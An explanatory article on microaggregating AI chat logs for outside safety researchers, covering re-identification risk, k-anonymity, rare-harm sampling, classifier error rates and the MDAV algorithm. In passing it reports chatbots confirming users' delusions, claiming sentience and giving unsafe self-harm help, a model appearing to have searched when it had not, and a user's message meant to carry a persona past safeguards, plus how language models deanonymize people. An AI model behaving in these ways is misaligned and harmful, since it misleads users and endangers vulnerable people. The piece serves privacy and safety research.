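# Microaggregating AI deployment logs for outside safety researchers without losing the rare harmful cases

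## What deployment logs contain and what microaggregation does to them

Microaggregation is a way to publish data about individuals without publishing any one individual's values. The data holder puts similar records into groups of at least k, where k is a small number such as 3 or 10, and replaces the values in each group with the group's average. This preserves the averages for the whole dataset. Statisticians at Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, developed the method in the 1990s so that researchers could work with surveys of companies.

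AI companies now have a similar problem. They store the conversations people have with their systems, and outside safety researchers want to study the harmful ones, but the conversations are full of private information. Companies could use microaggregation to prepare them for release, but it changes unusual records the most, and harmful conversations are often unusual.

### Inside a deployment log

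A deployment log is a record of conversations between users and an AI system in real use, along with data such as the time, the product and the user's country. OpenAI (2026) says the data it collects include the user's IP address, browser, time zone and country, the date and time of each request, and device identifiers.

Company logs are rarely public, but two open datasets give an idea of how much these extra fields matter. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. They published a million conversations with timestamps, the user's state and country, and a hash of the IP address, a scrambled code that is the same each time that address appears. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration site where visitors try out different models. According to *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals by deployed models, its release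 includes the text, the language, the model's name and moderation scores, but no times or user identifier. A researcher who finds a hundred harmful conversations in it cannot tell whether they came from one person or many.

WildChat's hashed IP addresses can help link conversations from the same user, but only imperfectly, since a family or an office can share an address and one person can use several. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, used the addresses to link conversations that may come from the same user, and it includes a warning about its user-level results. This matters when counting "at least k records", because a record may mean all the values of one person or only those of one conversation.

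Many logs also contain harm labels, which mark a conversation as containing a given kind of harm. A classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) usually assigns them. The moderation scores in LMSYS-Chat-1M are a simple example. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, keeps a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as a violation of the usage policy. It keeps the classification scores for up to seven years, so a score can remain after the conversation has been deleted.

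Outside researchers can also turn to company analyses and public chat datasets, but neither serves them well. According to Anthropic, company analyses reflect real use but are often designed around the company's questions, while public datasets are open to any question but lean towards casual use. When Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations in a 2026 pilot, some questions that had worked on WildChat, a public dataset, produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. Zhao and colleagues found that WildChat had the richest variety of potentially toxic uses among the datasets they compared. But its users knew that strangers might read their chats, and someone with a serious plan to do harm presumably goes elsewhere.

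### Why deleting names is not enough

Specialists sort the columns of a dataset by what an intruder (someone who tries to learn about real people from the release) could do with each. *Measuring Risk*, an online guide for data producers, separates direct identifiers, such as names and passport numbers, from quasi-identifiers. A quasi-identifier, such as country, age band or time of use, does not name a person but can help identify one in combination with others, so deleting the names from a log may not be enough to protect the people in it. A confidential attribute is a sensitive value that an intruder would like to learn about a known person, such as a health condition. A harm label is also a confidential attribute, since few people would want an employer to know that a classifier had marked their chats for self-harm or fraud.

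Most of the re-identification risk comes from combinations of attributes. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, cite Latanya Sweeney's estimate from 2000 that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of the US population. *Measuring Risk* gives a smaller example, a table that lists the residence, gender, education and employment of ten people. Four of them have a combination that nobody else in the table shares.

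The usual remedy is k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if each combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k records. An intruder who knows all of a target's quasi-identifiers then finds at least k matching records and has at most a 1/k chance of picking the right one.

This protects against identity disclosure but not attribute disclosure. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) defines identity disclosure as connecting a released record to the person it belongs to, which is also called re-identification. Attribute disclosure means learning a fact about a known person, and it can happen even if nobody finds that person's record. Suppose a hospital publishes data in which every female patient aged 56 to 60 has cancer. An intruder who knows that a neighbour of that age is a patient there learns her diagnosis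 however many women are in the group, so a large k does not prevent this kind of disclosure. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives an example of each kind for chatbots: showing that a named person discussed their bankruptcy with Claude, and inferring that a particular person has a serious illness. The draft European guidelines on anonymisation that Anthropic follows cover both re-identification and inference about individuals.

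Conversation logs, unlike most surveys, also contain quasi-identifiers in the text itself. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. The researchers then removed the messages in which users explicitly described themselves and asked a language model to infer the users' demographics from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Its guesses relied on stereotypes. It classified half the women as men and placed no user over 45 in the right age bracket. The leak is therefore uneven, but a user's country can still be inferred from the text after the country column is deleted.

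It can then be easy to find the person's name. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, gave a language model with web search the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work. The model found the publication for six of them, and each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of these publications were dissertations, which have only one author. Li argues that a niche research project, described in its own jargon, works as a quasi-identifier by itself. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used a comparable method to match pseudonymous writers on the forum Hacker News to their identities directly from raw text.

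Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. That is probably an undercount, because nobody outside Anthropic has the true identities to check against. To get around this, they wrote 822 artificial interviews about real people with public profiles and tested a set of language models as attackers. Even with every named entity (people, places, organisations) masked, at least one attacker succeeded on 85.3% of a sample of transcripts. That rate can't be applied to the average conversation, because the sample held only transcripts that were identifiable before masking, and people give more detail in an interview about their job than in a request to fix a spreadsheet. It does show that masking names did very little to protect distinctive conversations.

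### From company surveys to three numbers

Statistical offices have dealt with this conflict for decades through statistical disclosure control, which means changing or withholding parts of a dataset until the risk of disclosure is acceptable, while keeping as much of the information as possible. Some methods only remove detail, for instance by merging age bands. Others, including microaggregation, alter the values.

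Microaggregation grew out of a rule for printed tables. *Protecting Micro-data by Micro-aggregation* (Defays, 1997) recounts that most countries in the European Union refused to publish a table cell that covered fewer than three companies, or one in which a single company made up nearly all of the total. Eurostat held survey data that it could not legally pass on to scientists. From 1993, its staff explored applying the table rule to individual records. They would put companies into groups of three, as similar as possible so that none dominated, and release each group's averages as if they described a fictitious company. They borrowed part of the technique from the US tax authority. The main application was the Community Innovation Survey, which had data on 50,000 companies. A limited number of contractors analysed the altered records, and when Eurostat staff began to repeat the analyses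 on the originals, the relations between variables seemed intact.

Defays and Anwar (1998), in *Masking Microdata Using Micro-Aggregation*, give an example small enough to do by hand. Nine companies have the values 12, 21, 39, 40, 42, 47, 53, 58 and 60. With k = 3, the three lowest form a group:

(12 + 21 + 39) / 3 = 24

Each of the three companies now has the value 24. The next three become 43 and the last three 57. The total for all nine is still 372, so the overall mean is unchanged. In the upper two groups, where the values are close together, none changes by more than 4. But in the lowest group, the 12 doubles and the 39 drops by 15.

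Real data show the same thing on a larger scale. Defays and Anwar report these figures for one variable from a European innovation survey:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 272 | 2,383 | 177,183 |
| k = 3 | 272 | 2,369 | 159,207 |
| k = 5 | 272 | 2,331 | 125,056 |
| k = 10 | 272 | 2,274 | 103,871 |

At k = 10, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread, has fallen by less than 5%, while the largest value has fallen by 41%. Eurostat saw this as a merit of the method, because everybody recognises the biggest companies in business data. Defays and Anwar regard masking extreme values as a precondition for any confidentiality.

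Microaggregation does not automatically produce k-anonymity. In the nine-company example, Defays and Anwar sorted and averaged each column separately. This distorts the data less than grouping on all the columns together, but it left seven of the nine companies with a unique combination of three figures. To get k-anonymity, the holder must group the records using all the quasi-identifiers together, then replace each record's quasi-identifiers with its group's values.

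The same averaging works for numbers in a deployment log, such as message counts, the hour of use or a classifier's score, but not for the text of conversations. The nearest equivalent for text is a single summary that a language model writes for a group of similar conversations.

### Two meanings of "rare"

A record far from all others is the easiest to re-identify, so microaggregation blurs it most. This does little harm in a survey of innovation, because one unusual company hardly affects the relation between company size and research spending. In safety work, though, the unusual record may be the reason for the study. How serious this conflict is depends on which of two quite different situations "rare" describes.

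A one-off case resembles nothing else in the log. For example, one user might get a chatbot to help sabotage a particular kind of industrial equipment over one long conversation, when no other user has tried anything like it. A low-rate pattern makes up a tiny fraction of traffic but still includes many conversations. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusion in one conversation out of 10,000, a log of a million conversations contains 100 such cases.

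Suppose k is 10 and the harm label is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for any other. There is only one sabotage case, so its group must include nine harmless conversations, and the group's average label is 0.1. A reader of the release sees a slightly suspect group and cannot tell that one conversation in it was alarming. The 100 delusion cases could fill ten groups of their own, each with an average of 1, and the pattern would be easy to see.

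The 100 delusion cases could survive as a pattern if the grouping brings them together. But suppose the holder groups by country, hour and conversation length, which may have nothing to do with delusions. The million conversations then form 100,000 groups of ten, and the 100 cases scatter among them more or less at random. Most likely, every case ends up in a group with nine harmless conversations, and in the release they look exactly like 100 one-off cases. A pattern needs at least k members to survive, but a poor choice of grouping attributes can still destroy one that has enough.

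The number of members also depends on the size of the sample. Each study in Anthropic's pilot drew roughly 250,000 conversations, and a sample of that size would contain about 25 of the delusion cases. It would contain only two or three cases of a pattern ten times rarer, too few to form a group of ten, even though the full log might hold thousands. The holder can fix this by drawing a larger sample, but that won't help with the sabotage case if the log contains no others like it.

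The conversations in each group should also come from different people. If a hundred similar conversations all come from one account, releasing their average exposes that person almost as much as releasing one of the conversations would. Eurostat had the same worry about dominant companies, and there is no way to check for this problem in a log without user identifiers.

Low-rate patterns and one-off cases also differ in privacy risk. Anthropic's appendix treats the finding that some Claude users are job hunting as harmless, because it is true of millions and identifies nobody, but it treats a sensitive fact about the members of one recognisable local congregation as a disclosure. A low-rate pattern becomes less of a privacy risk as its membership grows. Researchers need to know facts about the group, such as how often the pattern occurs and how the system tends to respond, and the holder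 can publish these without the details of any one member. In a one-off case, the details that would teach a safety researcher something are largely the same ones that would let a stranger work out who wrote it, and no choice of k separates them.

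## Decide which harmful cases the researchers must be able to find

A data holder's choice of k, grouping attributes and sample size should depend on what the researchers want to find out. They may want to know how common a known harm is, in which contexts it concentrates, which harms nobody has noticed yet, or what happened in one incident. A few counts can show how common a harm is, but researchers can't reconstruct an incident from group averages.

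### What each question needs from the data

Researchers can measure how common a known harm is without reading the conversations. They need the number of conversations that contain the harm, the total number of conversations, and the error rates of the classifier that labelled them. Anthropic advises its research partners to take such counts from a classifier with fixed categories. It warns against using the sizes of groups of summarised conversations, because two runs on the same data produce different groups. It also recommends a "nothing notable" option, because a model that has to name a problem in every conversation will name one even when there is none.

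Researchers also need to know what the company removed. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic altered or withheld groups that made up 4.28% of the Stanford team's conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), it did so mainly because some groups described how users got around its safeguards. Withholding those descriptions is sensible, but 4.28% is more than 400 times the share of conversations that a 1-in-10,000 harm would affect, so an omission of that size could hide such a harm completely.

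To find out where a harm concentrates, researchers need the harm label alongside attributes such as topic, language or conversation length. A poor grouping can destroy the relation between these columns. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, by Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford (2026), used tables that crossed pairs of attributes. These showed, for instance, that conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones. Such tables don't show how three attributes combine, so researchers who suspect that a harm occurs mainly in long conversations late at night must ask for that combination in advance.

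A harm that nobody has noticed has no label, so researchers can find it only in the text or in summaries of the text, and only if similar cases stay close enough together for someone to see a pattern. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, and it's hard to imagine anyone adding a column for that beforehand. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the openings of real conversations, had the new model write the next response, and ran an automated audit on the results. They conclude that the audit would have caught the behaviour before release.

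To reconstruct an incident, researchers need complete transcripts with the messages in order, often from several conversations by the same person. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One user had a chatbot write a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into conversation after conversation. The repetition is visible only across conversations. In these logs, chatbots' claims to be sentient were also much more common in longer conversations.

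*DelusionEval* (2026) also uses such transcripts, testing how other models would continue conversation histories from 18 users who had been through delusional spirals. Current chatbots still showed the same kinds of behaviour. Group-level data do not allow this sort of work, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine how individual conversations developed. Moore and colleagues got their logs from users, from relatives and through a support organisation, rather than through a company.

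### How often serious harm occurs

The holder needs a rough idea of the rate before choosing a sample size. AI companies have published a few figures, each counted differently.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of a mental health emergency, regardless of how well ChatGPT responded. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

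Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how conversations might affect the user, analysing 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". In conversations rated severe for "reality distortion potential", Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied invented information. *Who's in Charge?* also counts conversations in which the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it.

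Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.4 itself misbehaved. They drew about 700,000 of its ChatGPT conversations from March 2026 and had another model grade the last response in each for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

| Source | What the figure counts | Unit | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly users | 70 |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Messages | 10 |
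| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Weekly users | 150 |
| OpenAI | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Messages | 50 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe reality distortion potential | Conversations | 76 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of an adopted distorted belief | Conversations | 48 |
| Williams and colleagues | Model reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | Responses | 5.2 |
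| Williams and colleagues | Model gives unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | Responses | 3.7 |
| Williams and colleagues | Model produces disallowed sexual content involving minors | Responses | 12.3 |

How common a harm appears depends heavily on the unit used to count it. OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania is seven times higher per weekly user than per message. A holder who promises researchers that they can find a harm occurring at a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore has to specify the unit, such as weekly users or messages.

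All of these figures also depend on automated graders. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the larger model's rating was within one step of the human rating more than 95% of the time. But on a four-step scale, a "moderate" case rated "severe" also counts as within one step, and the published rate of severe cases depends on telling those two ratings apart. The first filter lost slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations. It was also designed to exclude users with malicious intent, so the study doesn't measure how often people use Claude to harm others.

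Rates can also change between models. Williams and colleagues found 0.8 extremist responses per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.2 sample had only about 200,000 conversations, so the lower figure represents one or two cases and the size of the increase is very uncertain. The rate for the hate category rose from 17.8 to 39.0, based on many more cases. If a log spans two model versions, the holder should keep the version as an attribute.

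Despite these differences, the rates for serious harm mostly lie between about 4 and 150 per 100,000. A reasonable rate to plan for is 10 per 100,000, or 1 in 10,000.

### How large the sample has to be

When harmful cases occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample the size of those in Anthropic's pilot will contain 25 of them on average. The actual number will usually be between 15 and 35, so an estimate of the rate from one such sample can easily be off by 40%.

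Fifty cases reduce the margin to about 28% and are enough to fill five groups of ten. But a sample of 500,000 conversations, which contains 50 cases on average, has only about an even chance of containing at least 50. For a 95% chance, the holder needs a sample of about 622,000, which contains about 62.2 cases on average.

Comparing contexts takes far more data. Suppose a topic accounts for 5% of the traffic and the harm occurs there at the same rate of 1 in 10,000. A sample of 250,000 conversations would then include 12,500 on that topic, of which 1.25 would be harmful on average. To have a 95% chance of getting at least 50 harmful conversations on the topic, the holder would have to draw 12.4 million conversations from all traffic, or sample the topic more heavily and tell the researchers by how much.

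Differences between topics are easier to detect when the harm is strongly concentrated. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development. Even a modest sample would reveal a difference that large in something that common. Severe cases are much rarer, and splitting 25 of them among ten topics leaves two or three in each on average.

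Sometimes a sample contains no cases at all. This does not prove that the harm never occurs. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding nothing in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For a sample of 250,000 the limit is

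3 / 250,000 = 1.2 in 100,000.

Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as a conservative figure for a large chatbot. At that scale, a harm could occur 1,200 times a day and still have a 5% chance of not appearing in the sample.

One case of an unknown harm is rarely enough, because someone has to recognise it as part of a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times. A sample of 700,000 conversations meets this standard for types that occur at least 2.9 times per 100,000 conversations, or about 20 times in the sample on average. A sample of 250,000 meets it only for types that occur at least 8 times per 100,000, which narrowly includes a harm that occurs once in 10,000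 conversations.

These limits are optimistic for a microaggregated release because Williams and colleagues could audit every conversation in full, whereas outside researchers see only what remains after grouping. Even full access is not enough for the rarest failures, because a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million.

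### When false alarms outnumber the real cases

So far the arithmetic has assumed that every label is right. Suppose a log has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones. This share is its sensitivity. Its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves alone, and for rare harms almost everything depends on it:

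| Specificity | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 99.99% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 99.999% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Even if a classifier has 99% specificity, more than 99 out of 100 flags here are wrong, and the harm looks about 100 times as common as it is. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if the disease affects one person in 10,000.

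Averaging doesn't fix this. If the holder puts the flagged conversations into groups of ten, every group will have an average harm label of 1, even though most groups will contain no harmful conversations.

In principle, researchers can correct the total. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies a standard formula from 1978, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to language models that act as graders:

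true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first row of the table, the flagged rate is 0.010089. With the correct specificity of 0.99, the formula gives the right answer, 0.000089 / 0.89 = 0.0001. But if the holder believes the specificity is 0.9901, the answer more than doubles, to 212 cases, and if the holder believes it is 0.9899, the answer is minus 12. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that searched police crash reports for cases involving pregnancy, also warns that for events near 1 in 1,000, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect.

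Establishing a specificity that high takes a lot of checking. By the rule of three, a holder who wants to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations trigger a false alarm must check 30,000 of them and find no false alarms. Shao and colleagues tested each of their classification questions on ten WildChat conversations and revised the wording until the model agreed with the human labels on all ten. That may be adequate for categories that cover 20% or 40% of traffic, but it is too small a test for a rare harm, because ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with an error rate of about 26%. The error rate could be even higher, because the team had adjusted the wording to fit those ten conversations.

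Classifiers can also miss most cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that graded conversations with transaction agents and recognised only about a fifth of the known types of fault. When such a grader flags few or no conversations, researchers can infer almost nothing about the true rate.

Some labels measure something other than harm. Anthropic has a classifier for suicide and self-harm that also flags fictional stories on these subjects. Anthropic uses it to decide when to show the user a banner with crisis resources, so a false alarm does little harm. A researcher who treated each flag as a person in danger would overestimate the number of people at risk.

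The most useful remedy is to have a stronger model or authorised staff check the flagged conversations again. In the 99% example, this means checking about 10,000 conversations instead of a million. The holder can then publish how many flags the second check confirmed, along with an estimate of how many cases the first classifier missed.

### An example with 100 harmful conversations

The steps that follow need a common example, and an invented one has the advantage that we know where every harmful case is. The log has 1,000,000 conversations, and 100 of them are severely harmful, each from a different user. To separate the effects of averaging from classifier errors, assume at first that every harm label is correct. The 100 cases are of three kinds:

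- Sixty share one pattern. In each, the chatbot confirms a user's false belief that people are spying on them.
- Thirty fall into six patterns of five. In one of these, for instance, the chatbot tells people to stop taking a prescribed medicine.
- Ten resemble nothing else in the log. One of them is the industrial sabotage case.

If k is 10, the pattern of sixty can fill six groups, provided that the grouping puts its members together. A pattern of five is too small to fill a group, so its members will be grouped with other conversations. Lowering k to 5 or 3 would let it fill a group but would weaken privacy. No useful k would let any of the ten one-off cases form its own group, and systems that publish group summaries usually drop or merge very small groups.

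Sampling makes this worse. If the holder draws 250,000 conversations from the log, the sample will include about 15 of the sixty, enough for one group of ten. Each pattern of five has about a 76% chance of contributing at least one conversation, but only about a 10% chance of contributing three or more. Most of the small patterns that appear in the sample would look like one-off cases, even with k = 3. For this log, the holder should start from all one million conversations.

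The holder can then write down what the release has to achieve. Researchers should be able to find the pattern of sixty, estimate its size and see the contexts in which it occurs. For the patterns of five, the holder should decide whether finding them justifies a smaller k before seeing which choice gives the more flattering result. The ten one-off cases can still contribute to a published total, perhaps with random noise added, but anyone who needs to know what happened in them will need access to the transcripts.

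## Build the records and form the groups

Microaggregation works on a table with one record per row and one attribute per column, so the holder first has to convert the log into that form. The holder must decide whether a row represents a user or a conversation, which columns to protect, and how to measure similarity between rows. A standard algorithm can then form the groups.

### Users or conversations

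Each group should contain records from different people, but grouping algorithms put similar records together, and the conversation most like a given one often comes from the same person. Someone who asks a chatbot about the same illness every evening could fill a group of ten on their own.

Search companies faced this problem before AI companies did. In 2006, AOL released three months of search queries, about 21 million from 650,000 customers, to help search researchers. It had removed the customers' names but labeled all of each customer's queries with a number unique to that customer. As Erola Cañellas recounts in *Contributions to Privacy in Web Search Engines* (2013), two New York Times reporters traced customer 4417749 to a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. Lawsuits followed. In *User 4XXXXX9* (2007), Adar calls such releases a significant liability but adds that academics can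 hardly study real search engines without them.

The reporters could read all of the woman's queries together, so protecting each query separately would not have been enough. Erola Cañellas therefore treats each user's full search history as one record and groups the users. The thesis's first method counts two users as similar if they made a similar number of queries and those queries match in spelling, time and the sites clicked. For each group of k users, it builds one search history from the members' real queries and assigns it to all of them.

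Erola Cañellas tested this on 1,000 randomly chosen AOL users with 55,666 lines of queries in total. The released history revealed about half of the information in a user's own queries at k = 2 and about a tenth at k = 10. Analysts lost 10% of the information at k = 3 and 50% at k = 35. Erola Cañellas chose k = 3. The ten most popular queries remained the top ten at almost every setting, but popular queries are the easiest to preserve.

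The method has two weaknesses that matter for conversation logs. It releases real queries, so if a user searched for their own name, that query may appear word for word. It also draws queries from each group member in proportion to how many they made, so if one member made 900 and the other two made 50 each, 90% of the released history comes from one person. Grouping users with similar numbers of queries reduces this problem, but the heaviest users may have no close match in the log.

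Comparing spelling can also put the wrong users together. If the searches are "flu", "golf", "hypertension" and "football" and k = 2, an algorithm that compares word lengths would pair flu with golf, while one that compares meanings would pair flu with hypertension. In *Semantic microaggregation for the anonymization of query logs*, Erola, Castellà-Roca and colleagues (2011) compared meanings using the Open Directory Project, a catalogue of websites that human editors sorted by topic. Language models can now compare the meanings of whole conversations.

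For a deployment log, a user's record might contain the number of conversations, the country, the usual time of use and one or more risk scores from a classifier. Averaging a user's risk scores can hide a rare high score before any grouping takes place. If 99 of a user's 100 conversations score 2 and one scores 90, the average is 2.88, which looks harmless. The holder should therefore also record the user's highest score, or the number of conversations above some threshold.

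Researchers who study single conversations will want one row per conversation. The holder can still protect users by requiring at least k different users in each group. To meet this requirement, the holder can keep all conversations and have the algorithm skip any candidate whose user is already in the group. This is better than keeping one randomly chosen conversation per user, which would give a harmful conversation among a user's hundred only a 1% chance of being included. Skipping candidates spreads a heavy user's conversations over many groups, so the release must not include a user code that would link them again.

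Whether each row should cover one conversation or one user depends on the harm. A row per conversation works when a chatbot gives one piece of dangerous advice. If a delusion builds up over weeks, the warning signs may be visible only when the user's conversations are combined.

### Choose and scale the columns

k-anonymity assumes that the intruder knows the target's quasi-identifiers, as *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) points out. The holder therefore has to guess what an intruder could know. A colleague or partner may well know someone's country, language, device and usual hours, and perhaps the exact minute at which that person was using the chatbot. If the holder leaves the timestamp out of the quasi-identifiers and publishes it unchanged, it could single out a user whose other attributes are all well protected.

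Treating every column as a quasi-identifier is the cautious choice, but each extra column tends to make the records in a group less alike and the averages less accurate. Records that agree on three columns may differ widely when compared on thirteen. Columns that no researcher has asked for should be dropped.

The remaining columns need a common scale. If message counts run from 1 to 400 and risk scores from 0 to 1, the distance between two records depends almost entirely on the message counts. The usual solution is to subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that every column has mean 0 and variance 1. The holder can reverse the scaling after averaging.

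Even when columns are on equal scales, some may need to count more than others in the distance between records. *Microdata*, a chapter of the handbook by Hundepool and colleagues, says that each column needs a weight and that the right weight is often not obvious. For a safety release, the weights should depend on the researchers' questions. If researchers want to compare topics, the topic should count for more than the device.

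Scaling greatly widens the gap between the two values in a rare yes/no column. A harm label that applies to one in 10,000 conversations has a standard deviation of about 0.01. After scaling, each harmful conversation lies about 100 standard deviations from the average, far from the harmless ones and close to the other harmful ones. If the algorithm uses this column, it will tend to group the harmful conversations together. Researchers want this, but a group whose members all have the same sensitive label also discloses that label.

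Some columns have no natural average. Rodríguez-Hoyos, Estrada-Jiménez and colleagues (2020), in *The Fast Maximum Distance to Average Vector (F-MDAV)*, code marital status as 1 for married and 0 for single, so a group with one married person out of three gets the value 1/3. This coding becomes clumsy with dozens of countries, so it is simpler to group each country's records separately and merge the countries that have too few users. Hours also need care, because the ordinary average of 23:00 and 01:00 is noon. The holder can avoid this by representing each hour as the two coordinates of a point on a circle.

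### Average the quasi-identifiers or every column

Averaging the quasi-identifiers is enough to get k-anonymity. *Faster optimal univariate microaggregation* (Stamm and Schaub, 2024) gives an example with four patients aged 18, 22, 31 and 33. The release changes the ages to 20, 20, 32 and 32 and leaves the illness column unchanged. One patient in each pair is sick, so an intruder who knows a patient's age can't tell whether that patient is the sick one. If both patients listed as 20 were sick, the release would disclose it, as in the hospital example.

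Thaeter and Reischuk (2021), in *Scalable k-anonymous Microaggregation*, average every column, so the holder doesn't have to decide which attributes an intruder might know, and any complete row in the release appears at least k times. Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2015), in *t-Closeness through Microaggregation*, mention the alternative of keeping the original quasi-identifiers but breaking their link to the confidential attributes within each group. They consider this less damaging to the data than averaging, but it leaves a person's exact country and hours in the release, so an intruder could confirm that the person uses the chatbot.

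Publishing exact values instead of averages makes little difference for a single harm label. If ten records have the same quasi-identifiers and one carries the label, readers learn the same thing from the ten labels as from an average of 0.1. The choice matters much more for scores, because averaging can make a score of 90 unrecognisable. It also matters when researchers want to relate several confidential columns, such as the harm label, the topic and whether the model refused, because averaging each column hides which values belonged to the same conversation.

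A data holder who wants to keep rare cases visible should average the quasi-identifiers and change the confidential columns only as much as needed to protect them.

### Measure how tight the groups are

The best groups are those whose members differ least. The usual measure is the sum of squared errors, or SSE. For each record, the holder takes the distance to its group's average and squares it, then adds up the results. Erola Cañellas states the problem formally:

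minimise SSE = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ · d(xⱼ, vᵢ)²

Here xⱼ is record j, vᵢ is the average of group i, and d is the straight-line distance. The number uᵢⱼ is 1 if record j belongs to group i and 0 otherwise. Each record must belong to exactly one group, and each group must have at least k records. No group needs 2k or more records, because splitting it in two can't increase the SSE.

The SSE depends on the size and scale of the dataset, so Thaeter and Reischuk divide it by the total variation, which is the SSE that would result from putting all records into one group:

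information loss = SSE / total variation

A loss of 0% means that no averaged value has changed. A loss of 100% means that every record now has the overall average.

With one column, a computer can find the best groups quickly, because they always consist of neighbours in the sorted list. Stamm and Schaub's method takes time proportional to the number of records once they are sorted. With several columns there is no such order, and for k of 3 or more the problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that always finds the best groups in a reasonable time. Holders therefore use heuristics, which find good groups but don't guarantee the best ones.

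### MDAV, step by step

The standard heuristic is called MDAV, for maximum distance to average vector. It is still in use: *Forecasting Anonymized Electricity Load Profiles* (2025) applies it to electricity data. It starts with the most unusual records and works as follows:

1. Calculate the average of all records that are not yet in a group.
2. Find the record farthest from this average and group it with the k − 1 records nearest to it.
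3. Among the remaining records, find the one farthest from the record chosen in step 2, and group it with the k − 1 records nearest to it.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 as long as at least 3k records remain.
5. If at least 2k records are left, repeat steps 1 and 2 once. Put the rest into a final group.
6. Replace the values in each group with the group's average.

Suppose nine conversations have the risk scores 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 90, and k is 3. The average score is 12. The 90 is farthest from the average, so it forms the first group with its two nearest neighbours, the 4 and one of the 3s. Of the six scores left, the 1s are farthest from 90, so one of them forms the second group with its two nearest neighbours, the other 1 and a 2. The last group contains the remaining 2, 2 and 3.

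| Group | Average | SSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 3, 4, 90 | 32.33 | 4,988.67 |

The overall average is still 12. The total SSE is 4,990 and the total variation is 6,852, so the information loss is about 73%. Nearly all of this comes from the group with the 90, and the other six scores have hardly changed. Soria-Comas and colleagues count it as an advantage of microaggregation that an outlier distorts only its own group. But the one conversation a safety researcher would want to read now has the same score as two harmless ones.

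A better algorithm would not have helped. With only one column, we can check every possibility by looking at the last group in the sorted list, which must have three, four or five members:

| Last group | SSE of the last group | Lowest SSE for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 90 | 4,988.67 | 1.33 | 4,990.0 |
| 3, 3, 4, 90 | 5,634.00 | 1.20 | 5,635.2 |
| 2, 3, 3, 4, 90 | 6,057.20 | 1.00 | 6,058.2 |

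MDAV found the best solution. The loss is large because no other score is near 90, and any method that must put the 90 in a group of three has the same problem.

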